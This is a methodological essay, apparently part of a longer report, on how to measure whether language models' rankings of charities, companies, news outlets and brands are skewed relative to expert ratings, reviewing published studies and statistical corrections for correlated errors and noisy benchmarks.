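Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured something very close to the rank gap. They had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, rated 450 of the pairs by hand, and subtracted the human ratings from the models'. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these gaps had a correlation of about .65. The correlation was hardly higher for models from the same company, but it was about .74 when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. In a separate dataset of multiple-choice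 questions, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

A formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into an effective number of independent models. If k models have an average correlation of r, they are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

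independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven developers that judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors correlated at .39 on average, so the nine models were worth only 2.2 independent ones. Five would have been worth about 2, and no number of similar models could have exceeded 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Even when the nine agreed unanimously, they were right only 91% of the time.

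At the correlation of .65 from the résumé study, five models provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. This matters for a rule such as the institute's, which treats an effect in four of five models as strong evidence. If size had no real effect and the models were independent, at least four would show a significant skew in the same direction about four times in a million. If their gaps correlate at .65, this would happen about one time in a hundred. A researcher testing 17 coefficients would then have up to a 16% chance of finding at least one false skew shared by four or more models.

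New organizations are therefore a better replication than new models, but they don't remove every shared source of error, because part of the .65 probably comes from the human ratings. Both models' gaps are calculated by subtracting the same human rating, so any error in that rating shifts both gaps in the same direction. If the human ratings contain as much random error as each model's, the gaps will correlate at .5 even between models that have no errors in common. Adding more models doesn't remove this part of the agreement, and measuring it requires a second, independent expert rating.

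## When does the pattern come from the experts and not from the model?

A rank residual depends on two rankings, and a skew in either can produce a pattern. Suppose that every charity has a true quality Q, and that both the model and the experts judge it perfectly except for a preference for large charities. With quality and size in standard deviations, and A standing for size, the model's score M and the experts' score E are

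$$M = Q + mA \qquad\qquad E = Q + dA$$

where m is the model's preference and d is the experts'. It follows that M = E + (m − d)A, so a regression of the model's score on the experts' score and size gives size a coefficient of m − d. If both favour large charities by .3, the coefficient is zero and the regression misses the preference altogether.

### How much experts disagree

How much to suspect the experts as the source of a pattern depends on the field. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) note in *Aggregate Confusion* that credit ratings from different agencies correlate at .99, partly because they all estimate the probability of default. Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies agree much less. Across six ESG raters and 924 companies, correlations ranged from .38 to .71 and averaged .54. For governance alone, the average was .30. Some companies in the top 10% of Sustainalytics'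 ratings were below average in another rater's, so a model that agreed perfectly with one rater would have large residuals against another.

To find out why, the researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and labour practices, and rebuilt each rating from its category scores. Differences in how raters measured the same category accounted for 56% of the divergence. For example, one rater might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. Another 38% came from scope, because some raters cover matters that others ignore. Only 6% came from the weights, so a researcher can't make two ESG ratings agree by reweighting their parts.

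Some of the measurement differences follow a pattern. A company that scores well with a rater in one category tends to score well with the same rater in the others, and this halo effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Adding more categories from the same rater won't average out such errors. If the halo effect mostly benefits well-known companies, it skews the ratings in their favor.

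### Size, country and sector in expert ratings

Large companies tend to get better ESG ratings. A common explanation is that many raters mark a company down when it doesn't publish data, and large companies can afford the staff to publish it. Refinitiv, one of the main raters, said it had minimized this effect, but Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel (2023) still found it in the ratings in *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data*.

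Large companies may really perform better, so regressing two kinds of expert score on the same attributes is more informative. *Sustainability Matters* (He, Lohre and van Zanten, 2025) did this for 3,973 companies. One score was Refinitiv's ESG rating. The other was the asset manager Robeco's SDG score, which measures how far a company helps or harms the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as clean water. The ESG ratings rose with all four measures of size (staff, assets, market value and revenue) and were higher for companies in developed markets. The SDG scores were flat or fell slightly with size and did not differ significantly between developed and emerging markets.

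All three researchers list Robeco as an affiliation, so they had an interest in finding its scores free of bias. But they also tested ESG and SDG scores from MSCI, a competitor, and found results in the same direction, though less statistically significant. They suspected that the slight penalty for size in Robeco's scores came from scandals, which the public is more likely to notice at large companies. When they removed the part of the score that penalizes scandals, the size coefficients shrank by at least half. An expert score can therefore reflect some of the media exposure that a researcher hopes to find only in the model.

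The comparison shows that a language model's apparent skew could change with the choice of benchmark. It doesn't prove that ESG ratings overrate large companies, because those ratings mostly concern whether sustainability problems threaten a company's profits, and large companies may manage that risk better. The two kinds of score were also almost uncorrelated, which points to another problem. If a model's ranking has no relationship to the expert ranking, the slope on the expert rank is close to zero and the residual is just the model's rank minus the average. Regressing that residual on size then describes only the model's ranking, not how it differs from the experts'.

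Sector patterns are especially easy to misread because ESG raters score companies against their peers and, as *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) points out, often define the peer groups differently. MSCI and S&P share an industry classification, while Refinitiv and Sustainalytics each have their own. One rater could compare a maker of electric buses with carmakers, and another could compare it with manufacturers of heavy machinery. If a sector coefficient changes when the researcher switches raters, these different definitions may be the only reason.

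### What charity evaluators reward

Charity evaluators differ even more in what they try to measure. GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends a small number of charities, lists four criteria in its *How We Work*: evidence that the programme works, cost-effectiveness, room for more funding, and transparency. Charity Navigator covers far more organizations. According to its *Giving with Confidence* (2026), it now uses 49 metrics in four groups: finance and accountability, impact, leadership, and workplace culture and pay.

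When asked which charity has the more positive impact on the world, a model could reasonably rank charities by total impact, which grows with size, while GiveWell ranks them by impact per dollar. Large charities would then have positive residuals even if the model's assessment of every charity's work were correct. An excellent charity that can't use more money would also have a positive residual, because GiveWell has a reason to leave it off its list. GiveWell's list is also too short for a regression with several attributes.

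No evaluator ranks thousands of charities by cost-effectiveness, and there may be no good way to do it. Rethink Priorities' *Impact ranking database*, a feasibility study that Charity Navigator commissioned in 2024, considered three methods for ranking more than 230,000 charities and advised against all of them. For arts charities, the researchers couldn't find a workable definition of impact. One of the rejected methods was to have a language model rate the charities. Some of the study's doubts concerned the models of 2024, but its objection that tax forms contain too little information to judge cost-effectiveness applies to any model.

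Evaluators with similar aims can also disagree. CharityWatch's *F-Rated Charities Receive Top Ratings & Seals From Nonprofit Trade Associations* (2023) gives examples of charities that CharityWatch had failed and Charity Navigator had rated highly. The AMVETS National Service Foundation, for instance, had an F from CharityWatch and three stars out of four from Charity Navigator. CharityWatch uses audited accounts to grade charities on how efficiently they spend donations. Charity Navigator took many of its figures from unaudited tax forms, and finance and accountability made up only 32% of its overall score at the time. CharityWatch is a competitor and picked the examples itself. However, Davydenko's *Information Asymmetry, Organizational Performance, and Private Giving* (2020) compared the services' grades more systematically and also concluded that they often send donors conflicting signals.

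CharityWatch criticises ratings based on a single tax form. Large charities often consist of several legal entities that file separate forms, so one form can miss costs that another entity pays. This error would favour large charities, and a model that ranked them correctly would appear to be biased against them.

Whether the experts rate an organization also depends on its attributes. Charity Navigator may leave a charity unrated if it is less than three years old or has revenue below $200,000, so a regression against its star ratings can't show how a model ranks the youngest and smallest charities.

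### How noise in the expert scores creates a false skew

Random error in the expert scores can create a false skew even when the experts have none. Suppose the model measures true quality exactly (M = Q), and the experts observe quality with an error u that is unrelated to everything else (E = Q + u). Let λ be the reliability of the expert score. Since Q has variance 1, E has variance 1/λ. Let r be the correlation between size and quality.

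The regression finds a slope b on the expert score and a coefficient c on size such that what is left over, M − bE − cA, is unrelated to both E and A. This gives two equations:

$$1 = \frac{b}{\lambda} + cr \qquad\qquad r = br + c$$

The second equation gives c = r(1 − b). Substituting this into the first gives

$$b = \frac{\lambda(1-r^2)}{1-\lambda r^2} \qquad\qquad c = \frac{r(1-\lambda)}{1-\lambda r^2}$$

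If λ is .7 and r is .5, then b is .64 and c, the coefficient on size, is .18, even though neither the model nor the experts favour large charities.

The pattern can come from the experts because their scores are imperfect evidence of quality. Suppose a large charity and a small one have the same expert score. If large charities are better on average, the large one is probably better, because the experts are more likely to have underrated it. A model whose ranking reflects this difference places the large charity higher. The regression includes no measure of true quality, so the difference appears as an effect of size.

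The table shows the false coefficient for other values.

| Reliability of expert score | r = .3 | r = .5 | r = .7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | .03 | .06 | .13 |
| .7 | .10 | .18 | .32 |
| .5 | .16 | .29 | .46 |

The false skew has the same sign as the attribute's real relationship with quality, and it disappears if there is no relationship. A coefficient of .18 puts large charities about a tenth of the list higher than small charities with the same expert score, if half of the charities are large. A bigger sample makes the false skew more likely to be statistically significant. If the model's scores contain as much random error as the experts', a study of about 210 charities would find it significant four times out of five. Corrections for multiple testing do little to prevent this, because the coefficient really differs from zero.

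With preferences on both sides as well as noise, the coefficient on size becomes

$$m - bd + r(1-b)$$

where b is the same slope as before, calculated from the reliability the expert scores would have without their preference for size. In the example, an expert preference of .29 for large charities would exactly cancel the false skew. A coefficient of zero is therefore no proof that either side is neutral.

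The rank gap, despite its faults, is less prone to this error. If the two rankings are equally noisy and neither is skewed, size has the same correlation with both, so it is unrelated to the gap. If only the experts' ranking is noisy, as in the example, size has a correlation of .50 with the model's ranking and .42 with the experts', which leaves a false effect of .08 on the gap. If the model's ranking is noisier, the false effect is negative. Researchers can report results for the gap alongside the main regression. If the two sets of results conflict for an attribute, noise is a likely cause.

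### Correcting for the noise

The correction requires an estimate of λ. If two raters measure the same thing equally well and their errors are independent, the correlation between their scores equals the reliability of each. For ESG ratings, the average correlation between raters is .54, which would imply a false coefficient of .27 for an attribute that correlates with quality at .5. This estimate is rough because some of the disagreement comes from raters measuring different things.

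The easiest remedy is to average several raters. The average of k equally reliable raters with independent errors has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\lambda}{1+(k-1)\lambda}$$

Averaging the scores of three raters who each have a reliability of .7 raises the reliability to .875, which reduces the false coefficient from .18 to .08. But averaging GiveWell's judgements with Charity Navigator's would mostly mix answers to two different questions.

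An errors-in-variables regression removes the expected effect of the noise directly. The researcher multiplies the variance of the expert score by λ before solving the two equations. In the example, the first equation becomes 1 = b + cr, which gives the correct solution, b = 1 and c = 0. However, the result is sensitive to λ. If the true reliability is .7 and the researcher uses .54, the coefficient on size is −.22, a false skew in the opposite direction, so it is best to report results for a range of plausible reliabilities.

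With a second rater, the researcher doesn't need to assume a value for λ. The researcher first predicts the first rater's score from the second rater's score and the attributes, then runs the main regression with that prediction in place of the first rater's actual score. The first rater's random errors drop out because the second rater's score can't predict them. Economists call this method two-stage least squares and the second rater's score an instrument.

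*ESG Confusion and Stock Returns* (Berg, Koelbel and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to seven ESG raters to estimate how ratings relate to share returns. The median correction multiplied the coefficient on the rating by 2.1. From the size of the corrections, the paper estimated that noise made up between 24% and 98.5% of the variation in a rating, depending on the rater. The highest figures are doubtful because the largest correction was for Truvalue Labs, whose uncorrected coefficient was smaller than its standard error and whose ratings may measure something different from the rest. In simulations, the method did better than a simple average, which gives the noisiest rater as much weight as the best one.

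In that study, the noisy rating was the variable of interest, so removing the noise made its effect larger. In a study of skew, the expert score is a control, and removing its noise raises its slope. That leaves less for size to explain, so the false effect of size shrinks. The correction also reduces precision. For MSCI's ratings, it doubled the standard error.

The method assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated to one another, to true quality and to the other predictors. Raters that fill in missing data the same way will break the first assumption. With at least two instruments, researchers can test whether the instruments give the same answer. Berg and colleagues had to drop Moody's as an instrument in almost every case, most probably because its errors were correlated with those of other raters. The test can't detect a flaw that all the raters share.

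The method also does not remove the experts' own skew. Once the noise is gone, the coefficient on size is again m − d, where d is the size preference of the rater whose score the researcher corrected. If ESG raters favour large companies because those companies publish more data, a neutral model will still appear to disfavour them.

### When the model has read the ratings

A model's judgement may not be independent of the experts', because models have probably been trained on many published ratings and some can look them up. For example, Charity Navigator has announced a partnership in which Perplexity, an AI search service, integrates its ratings and data. A researcher who compared Perplexity's ranking of charities with Charity Navigator's star ratings would partly be comparing those ratings with themselves.

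Copying the expert scores makes a model look more accurate and less skewed. Suppose half of the model's score is the expert score and the other half is its own judgement. The copied half adds nothing to the residual, so the coefficient on size is half what it would be for the model's own judgement alone. High agreement then doesn't independently confirm that the experts are right. If the experts favour large charities, the model will pass that preference on to its users, and the regression won't reveal it.

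Copying can also bias the correction for noise if the model has copied the rater used as the instrument. If half of the model's score comes from that rater, the corrected coefficient in the example is −.14 when it should be zero. Copying the rater whose score the researcher is correcting does not cause this problem. The best instrument is a rating the model is unlikely to have had access to, such as one available only to paying clients.

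A pattern can also appear because the model was trained on outdated ratings. Charity Navigator's *Spring 2026 Rating Methodology Update* (2026) announced a move from scoring "participation" to scoring "quality". In the sections on leadership and on feedback from the people a charity serves, charities used to earn points for taking part, and now earn them for the quality of their answers. Suppose many small charities lost points because their answers were brief. A model trained on the earlier ratings would rank these charities higher than the new ratings do, and a researcher would report that the model favors small charities.

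ESG ratings have also changed. LSEG, the London Stock Exchange's parent company, acquired Refinitiv's ESG data business in 2021, then rebuilt the scores and launched new ones in 2026. A researcher should therefore compare a model's ranking with both the latest edition and the one that was current when the model's training text ended. If a skew appears only in the comparison with the latest edition, outdated information is the likely cause. Entering both editions in one regression would also show which one the model's ranking follows more closely.

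The researcher can check for copying by asking the model, with web search turned off, to state each organization's rating. If the model agrees with the experts much more closely on organizations whose ratings it can state, it may be copying. But those organizations are also likely to be better known, so the model may have more information about them. Organizations first rated after the training text ended provide a cleaner test, because that text can't include their ratings. Charities newly rated by Charity Navigator will often be young or newly above its revenue threshold, so the results may not apply to older and larger ones.

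### Assigning the skew to one side

The first test is to repeat the regression against several expert rankings, using the same organizations and attributes. Suppose the coefficient on size is .20 against one rater and −.05 against another. The model's ranking is the same in both regressions, so the difference must come from the experts' preferences, noise in their rankings or what they measure. A coefficient that stays at about .20 against four raters with different methods is better evidence of a skew in the model, though the evidence is weaker if all four rely on the same company reports.

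Restricting the test to organizations that every expert has rated can change the sample a lot. In the study of six ESG raters, 924 companies had ratings from all six, while MSCI alone covered 9,662. Every rater's average rating was higher in the common sample, which suggests that the restriction removed mainly weaker companies. The researcher should also run each regression on the rater's full list to check whether losing these companies changed the result.

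In a second test, the researcher leaves out the model and regresses one expert ranking on another, with the same attributes as before. If size has a coefficient of .18 in this regression, a coefficient of .20 for the model is not unusual.

Running this regression in both directions helps to separate noise from skew. With two equally noisy raters and no preferences, the values in the earlier example give size a coefficient of .18 whichever rater is the outcome. The two raters cannot each favour large charities more than the other does, so two equal positive coefficients point to noise. If the first rater also has a preference of .4 for large charities, the coefficient is .58 when that rater is the outcome and −.07 when the other one is. The difference between the two coefficients reflects the relative preference, but not which rater is right.

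Determining whether the pattern comes from the experts or the model requires evidence from outside the rankings, such as later defaults for credit ratings or later share prices for investment recommendations. Suppose a rating agency's grades imply that 4% of small companies will default within two years, while the model's estimates imply 5%. If 3% default, both overestimated the risk, and the model overestimated it by more. Random errors largely cancel out in these averages if the group is large.

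The groups have to be large. With 1,000 small companies, a default rate of 3% has a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 4%, which excludes the model's 5% but not the agency's 4%. The outcomes must also come after the model's training text ends, or the text may include them.

Good outcome measures for charities are hard to find. Growth in donations is unsuitable because donors respond to the ratings themselves. Charity Navigator's new impact reporting tool calculates a cost per outcome, which is closer to what a researcher needs, but it uses figures that the charities supply and label as guesses, estimates or direct measurements. The tool was a pilot for the first 500 participants when Charity Navigator announced it in 2026.

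## What have comparisons with outside ratings found?

The best evidence comes from studies of news outlets, because experts have rated thousands of them and researchers have asked language models to do the same. Studies of companies and brands lack a proper expert ranking, and the only tests on charities are informal.

### News outlets

Yang and Menczer came closest to the full procedure. They gave models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility rating between 0 and 1 for each. They compared the ratings with expert scores that combined six sources, including NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. The final version, posted in February 2025, covers nine models, and all nine rated 3,077 of the sites.

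The models' ratings of those 3,077 sites had an average rank correlation of .79 with one another and .50 with the experts' ratings. Agreement with the experts varied little from model to model, and an older model, GPT-3.5, also reached .50.

Yang and Menczer also divided the sites into ten groups by popularity. The correlation with expert ratings within each group showed no clear trend from the most popular group to the least. This doesn't rule out a skew toward famous sites, because a model could rate every popular site too high and still put the sites within each group in roughly the right order.

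Larger models also declined to rate sites more often. In a hand check of 200 sites, the smaller models in each family made more errors, such as rating a site they had failed to identify. An obscure site may therefore have no residual for a large model, and a small model's residual for it may be meaningless. Prama and Islam found the same difference between large and small models in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, which tested nine models on the country's 20 most popular outlets.

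### How much of the departure the models share

The two averages are enough to estimate how strongly two models' rank residuals correlate. If two models correlate with each other at .79 and each correlates with the experts at .50, the correlation between their residuals is

$$\frac{.79 - .50^2}{1 - .50^2} = \frac{.54}{.75} = .72$$

The expert scores predict 25% (.50²) of the variation in a typical model's ranking. Another 54% is common to the models but unrelated to the expert scores, and the remaining 21% is particular to each model. Models from three competing companies therefore share most of their departure from the experts. Because the nine models' residuals correlate at .72, they provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent models, according to the formula for the effective number of models.

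Random errors in the expert scores could produce some of this agreement, but probably not much. If the models agreed only because they all tracked true credibility, the reliability of the expert scores would have to be as low as .32 (.50²/.79) to explain their weak correlation with the models. The reliability of the combined expert score is probably far higher, because its six sources agree well with one another. At a reliability of .9, the correlation between the models' residuals would still be .71.

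The models and the experts may instead be rating different things. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarize descriptions of each site from their training text, because the models' explanations for high ratings often mention that a site is well established and reputable. NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, by contrast, follow written criteria. If the models mostly rate reputation, they will agree with one another wherever they were trained on the same descriptions.

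*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found similar agreement with a different method. The researchers showed twelve models pairs of news stories with the same content but attributed to different outlets, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. Models with strong preferences ranked the outlets in much the same order. However, a model's ranking in this test often differed from its ranking when asked about the outlets directly, so a skew in direct ratings might not appear in the articles a model selects.

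### The political skew

Yang and Menczer classified the 2,683 sites with partisan audience scores as left- or right-leaning, subtracted each site's expert score from the model's rating, and compared the average gap in the two groups. Relative to the expert scores, seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites higher than right-leaning ones by a statistically significant margin. The exceptions were GPT-4 and o1-mini.

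This test uses the gap instead of the residual, and gaps usually fall as the expert score rises. With a correlation of .50, they fall unless the models' ratings are more than twice as spread out as the experts'. Left-leaning sites had higher expert scores on average, so a model with no political preference would seem to favour the right. The seven models leaned left anyway, which makes the finding more convincing. A regression that included the expert score would probably show a larger skew, although random error in the expert scores could account for part of the increase.

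The size of the skew is harder to judge because the paper reports only t-statistics for most models, and these grow with the number of sites. If the 2,683 sites were evenly divided between left and right, a difference of only 0.11 standard deviations would be significant four times out of five. The t-statistics also can't be compared directly between models, because a model that refuses to rate more sites has fewer in its test. The smaller sample may be one reason GPT-4's result was not significant.

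A difference that small could easily come from another attribute, such as popularity. If left-leaning sites were somewhat more popular (a correlation of .2) and each standard deviation of popularity raised the gap by .3 standard deviations, left-leaning sites would have an average gap 0.12 standard deviations higher even if the model had no political preference. With this many sites, that difference would be statistically significant almost nine times in ten.

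A regression could separate these explanations by predicting each model's rating from the expert score, popularity, and the original partisanship score rather than a left-or-right label. It should also include whether a site is local or national and who owns it, since many local sites belong to the same chain and a model may treat them alike. The popularity coefficient would also show whether the models overrate well-known sites. Yang and Menczer have published their code and data, so another researcher could run this regression without querying the models again.

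Any estimate would also depend on the prompt. Yang and Menczer added a sentence telling the model that it identified as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican. All nine models favoured right-leaning sites in the Republican role, and all except o1-mini favoured left-leaning sites in the Democratic role. In the Independent role, five models showed no significant preference and four still leaned left, though less than in the Democratic role.

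Every model also agreed more closely with the experts in the Independent role than in its default setting. Averaging the ratings from all three roles worked about equally well. Combinations of model and role with a stronger political skew tended to agree less with the experts, but this relationship was significant only for combinations that favoured the right (ρ = −.67, p = .02). Since one sentence can reverse the skew, a regression on the default ratings describes a model under one particular prompt. A search product that adds its own hidden instructions could give different results.

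### Later models and other raters

Two later studies include somewhat newer models, though neither covers the leading ones of late 2026. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, tested six models, including DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model labeled news outlets reliable or unreliable based on the text of 2,286 homepages. The models correctly labeled 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rates unreliable. They made more mistakes on the outlets it rates reliable, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick labeled about a third of those unreliable.

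Among the outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. This comparison nearly controls for the expert rating, because the outlets all have the same NewsGuard verdict, but that verdict has only two levels. If the reliable right-leaning outlets tend to be closer to the cutoff, a model that judged every outlet fairly would still reject them more often.

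The samples are also smaller than they seem. Loru and colleagues drew 40 outlets from each combination of political orientation and reliability, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. The smallest group had only 40 outlets, so a rejection rate of 30% in that group would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points no matter how many draws they made.

*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared ratings from Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B with those from Media Bias/Fact Check for 27 American and 20 German outlets. The correlations for credibility were much higher than in the earlier study, at .80 to .84 for the American outlets and .86 to .93 for the German ones. With 27 outlets, a correlation of .80 has a 95% confidence interval from about .60 to .91, so small samples alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

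Better models might explain the agreement, but so might the choice of outlets, which were well known enough to appear in opinion surveys and ranged widely in quality. The ratings may also have been in the models' training data. Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides, another rater of news outlets, appeared in 1.8% of GPT-OSS's explanations and in a handful of Llama's. A model can draw on a rating without naming it, so these figures don't show how much of the agreement comes from memorized ratings.

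Wenzel Neves and colleagues also compared the models' ratings of American outlets with surveys of how much the public trusts them. The correlations were .36 to .44 for Democrats and −.24 to −.01 for Republicans. The experts' ratings had a similar pattern, with correlations of .72 for Democrats and −.47 for Republicans. The researchers suggest that models may appear left-leaning because they agree with the experts, not because of a political preference of their own. This is a warning for studies that compare models only with public opinion, but it doesn't explain the results of Yang and Menczer or of Loru and colleagues, who measured how the models' ratings differed from the experts'.

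The correlations in this study are also hard to reconcile. The expert ratings correlated at .77 with Independents' trust and at .80 or more with the models' ratings. If each model's ranking of the same outlets was the same in both comparisons, it would have to correlate with Independents' trust at .24 or higher, but the reported correlations range from −.05 to .14. The likely reason is that the prompts used different scales, one for factual reporting and one for trustworthiness. If so, a small change in the question altered the models' rankings considerably.

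The paper also marks a correlation of .23 as significant at a threshold of .0125, but with only 27 outlets, a correlation would need to be about .47 to meet that threshold. The researchers may have counted answers to repeated prompts as separate observations.

A model can also lean to one side politically while citing only outlets that experts consider credible. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that when models were tested with web search, NewsGuard considered nearly 99% of the sources they cited generally credible, yet the mix leaned left. To tell whether the models favored left-leaning outlets, a researcher would need to know which other credible articles the search had returned.

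### American companies

The investment study by Dimino and colleagues includes the pairwise choices needed to study skew, but no expert ranking to compare them with. Four Qwen models judged each pair of companies in both orders, and a company's score was its average probability of being chosen.

These scores correlated with market value (.45 to .50, depending on the model) and with free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment (.49 to .51). Rank correlations with market value varied much more, from .24 to .59. For Qwen3-8B, the ordinary correlation was .48 and the rank correlation only .24, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A few giant companies probably account for much of that model's ordinary correlation.

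The number of companies is uncertain. The paper reports about 150 in some places and about 300 in another, while the confidence intervals imply about 100 for market value and 86 for free cash flow.

The models also rated communication services and technology higher than energy and everyday consumer goods. Among narrower industries, they rated software and entertainment high and tobacco and packaged foods low. Chance explains only part of these differences. The rest could reflect a skew or a sensible assessment of which industries have better prospects.

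Whether the .45 correlation between the model's rankings and market value is a skew depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark is market value, on the grounds that it reflects the judgement of all investors, the correlation measures how closely the model's rankings match that judgement. If the benchmark is future returns, and large companies do not earn higher returns than small ones, the correlation is an unjustified skew toward large companies.

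With a ranking by financial analysts, the answer would depend on how closely that ranking followed size. With every variable in standard deviations, the coefficient on size is

$$\frac{r_{MS} - r_{ME}\,r_{ES}}{1 - r_{ES}^2}$$

where M is the model's score, E the analysts' ranking and S market value. If the analysts' ranking correlated at .3 with both the model's score and market value, the coefficient on size would be .40. If it correlated at .6 with the model's score and .7 with market value, the coefficient would be .06. The correlation of .45 that Dimino and colleagues found is compatible with a strong skew toward large companies or almost none.

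Dimino and colleagues also asked which company was better for growth, for dividends, for low risk and so on. They conclude that the scores were "anchored", meaning that a company's score changed little from one question to another. The average variation was at most 0.22 on the log-odds scale, or about 5 percentage points when the two companies are evenly matched. This consistency resembles the halo effect in sustainability ratings, but 5 points could still be substantial if most companies' average scores were close together.

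### Brands, cities and universities

Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, studied the recommendations language models make in ordinary answers. Their method, ChoiceEval, starts with nine types of user, such as people on a budget or people interested in new technology. GPT-4o wrote 23 questions for each type on each of ten topics, 2,070 in total. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 these questions in March 2025, and used GPT-4o again to extract the first five recommendations from each answer.

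The same names came up repeatedly. GPT-4o recommended Tesla in 92% of its answers about electric cars and Samsung in 97% of those about smartphones. For eight topics, the researchers counted how often each model recommended American, European and Asian entities. They took the logarithm of the ratio between two regions' counts for each of nine types of user, then tested whether the average differed from zero. All three models recommended American entities significantly more often than European ones on every topic, except that DeepSeek recommended European cities more often for weekend trips.

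A value of zero means that the model recommended brands from each region equally often, which there is rarely reason to expect. GPT-4o recommended American laptops about 140 times as often as European ones, but hardly any large laptop makers are European. For smartphones, it recommended Asian brands about 1.4 times as often as American ones, which could still reflect a skew toward American brands if Asian companies make most of the good phones.

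The largest ratios are also partly a product of the formula. The researchers added 0.5 to each count to avoid dividing by zero. With 71 American recommendations and none from the other region, the formula gives a ratio of about 143 to 1. With ten times as many questions and the same pattern of answers, it would give about 1,421 to 1. The researchers also excluded any entity that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, so a region with many rarely mentioned brands could end up with a count of zero.

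The test shows that the preference is consistent across types of user, but not that American origin causes it. All nine averages involve the same few brands, so if a model recommends Tesla often for reasons unrelated to its country, every type of user will receive more recommendations for American brands. To estimate an effect of country, a researcher needs one observation per company and enough companies from each region.

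Rienecker and colleagues also made informal comparisons with outside lists. For two topics, they gave the number of top-ten entries from each region. The table uses these counts for a rough adjustment, dividing each model's ratio of American to European recommendations by the same ratio in the outside list.

| Topic | Model | Model's ratio | Outside list's ratio | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | GPT-4o | 4.4 | 1.33 | 3.3 |
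| Running shoes | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.8 | 1.33 | 3.6 |
| Running shoes | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.0 | 1.33 | 2.3 |
| Universities | GPT-4o | 8.6 | 0.80 | 10.7 |
| Universities | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.7 | 0.80 | 14.6 |
| Universities | DeepSeek-V3 | 13.2 | 0.80 | 16.5 |

The adjustment reduces the apparent favouritism toward American running shoe brands, because four of the top ten brands are American and three are European. It increases the apparent favouritism toward American universities, because the QS World University Rankings place five European universities and four American ones in the top ten. DeepSeek has the smallest excess for shoes and the largest for universities, which doesn't fit a simple pattern in which American models favour America and Chinese models are more balanced.

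These adjusted figures are still rough. If one European university in the QS top ten were American, GPT-4o's excess would fall from 10.7 to 6.9. The source cited for running shoes ranks footwear companies by revenue, so it may include companies that sell few running shoes. Counting only the first five recommendations also exaggerates small preferences, because a university that always came sixth would never be counted.

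Some of the other comparisons use the wrong benchmark. Nine of GPT-4o's ten most recommended cities for a weekend trip were American, and the researchers contrast this with a list of the cities that attract the most international visitors, eight of which are in Asia. But people often take weekend trips close to home. The questions were in English and didn't say where the user lived, so the models may have answered as if the user were American. That would also explain why they recommended Verizon and T-Mobile for phone service. Answering this way is a problem for a user in Sweden, where the researchers asked their questions, but it is different from overrating American companies.

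Over-representation counts as a skew only if the benchmark and the model's ranking address the same question for the same user. For example, a researcher could ask the model which universities are best for a physics student from a given country, and use expert scores for physics departments as the benchmark. A regression of the model's ranking on those scores and on region would show whether the model ranks American universities higher than European ones with the same score. Sales figures would be an unsuitable benchmark for quality, because a model that recommends good but little-known brands would appear to make mistakes.

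### Charities

Slama and colleagues produced the most thorough model rankings of charities and similar entities, but did not compare them with an expert benchmark. The other evidence is a few informal tests from 2026, in which people interested in effective giving typed questions into chatbots and scored the answers by hand.

In a one-hour exercise in January, two of them asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok six questions and scored each answer from 1 to 5 by how well it matched evidence-based recommendations. Answers to questions about the best charities in the world averaged 4.3, mostly because the chatbots cited GiveWell and the charities it recommends. Answers to one question about the best nonprofits in Africa averaged 2.2, and answers to one about helping animals averaged 1.3. For Africa, the chatbots seemed to list the largest organizations, which may indicate a bias toward size. But this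 evidence comes from only one question, and some answers depended heavily on a single web page.

In May, a tester in the San Francisco Bay Area asked ten versions of leading chatbots where they would give money. Eight put global health first, and only three mentioned animal welfare. The tester used private browsing modes, which may not hide a user's location or saved instructions, but someone else got similar answers to the same question through a service without personal settings. The wording made more difference in other trials. A question that began with a parent visiting a hospital with a child produced no recommendations of this kind.

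None of these tests measured rank residuals. They covered causes and whichever charities the chatbots mentioned, not a fixed list, and the scorers already favoured a particular approach to giving. High scores show that the chatbots often repeat GiveWell's recommendations, which are prominent online, but not how the chatbots would rank several hundred charities that GiveWell has never assessed.

*Value Leakage* made a more controlled but very small comparison, using five pairs of charities to test whether models' answers changed when a bet on the answer would benefit one of the two charities. Only Claude models showed a preference, and only in two pairs. They favoured Doctors Without Borders over Greenpeace and UNICEF over the Red Cross. Two pairs are too few to show which attribute matters, because the charities differ in several ways at once. Doctors Without Borders and Greenpeace, for example,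 differ in ways that include cause, size and political association.

### Founding date

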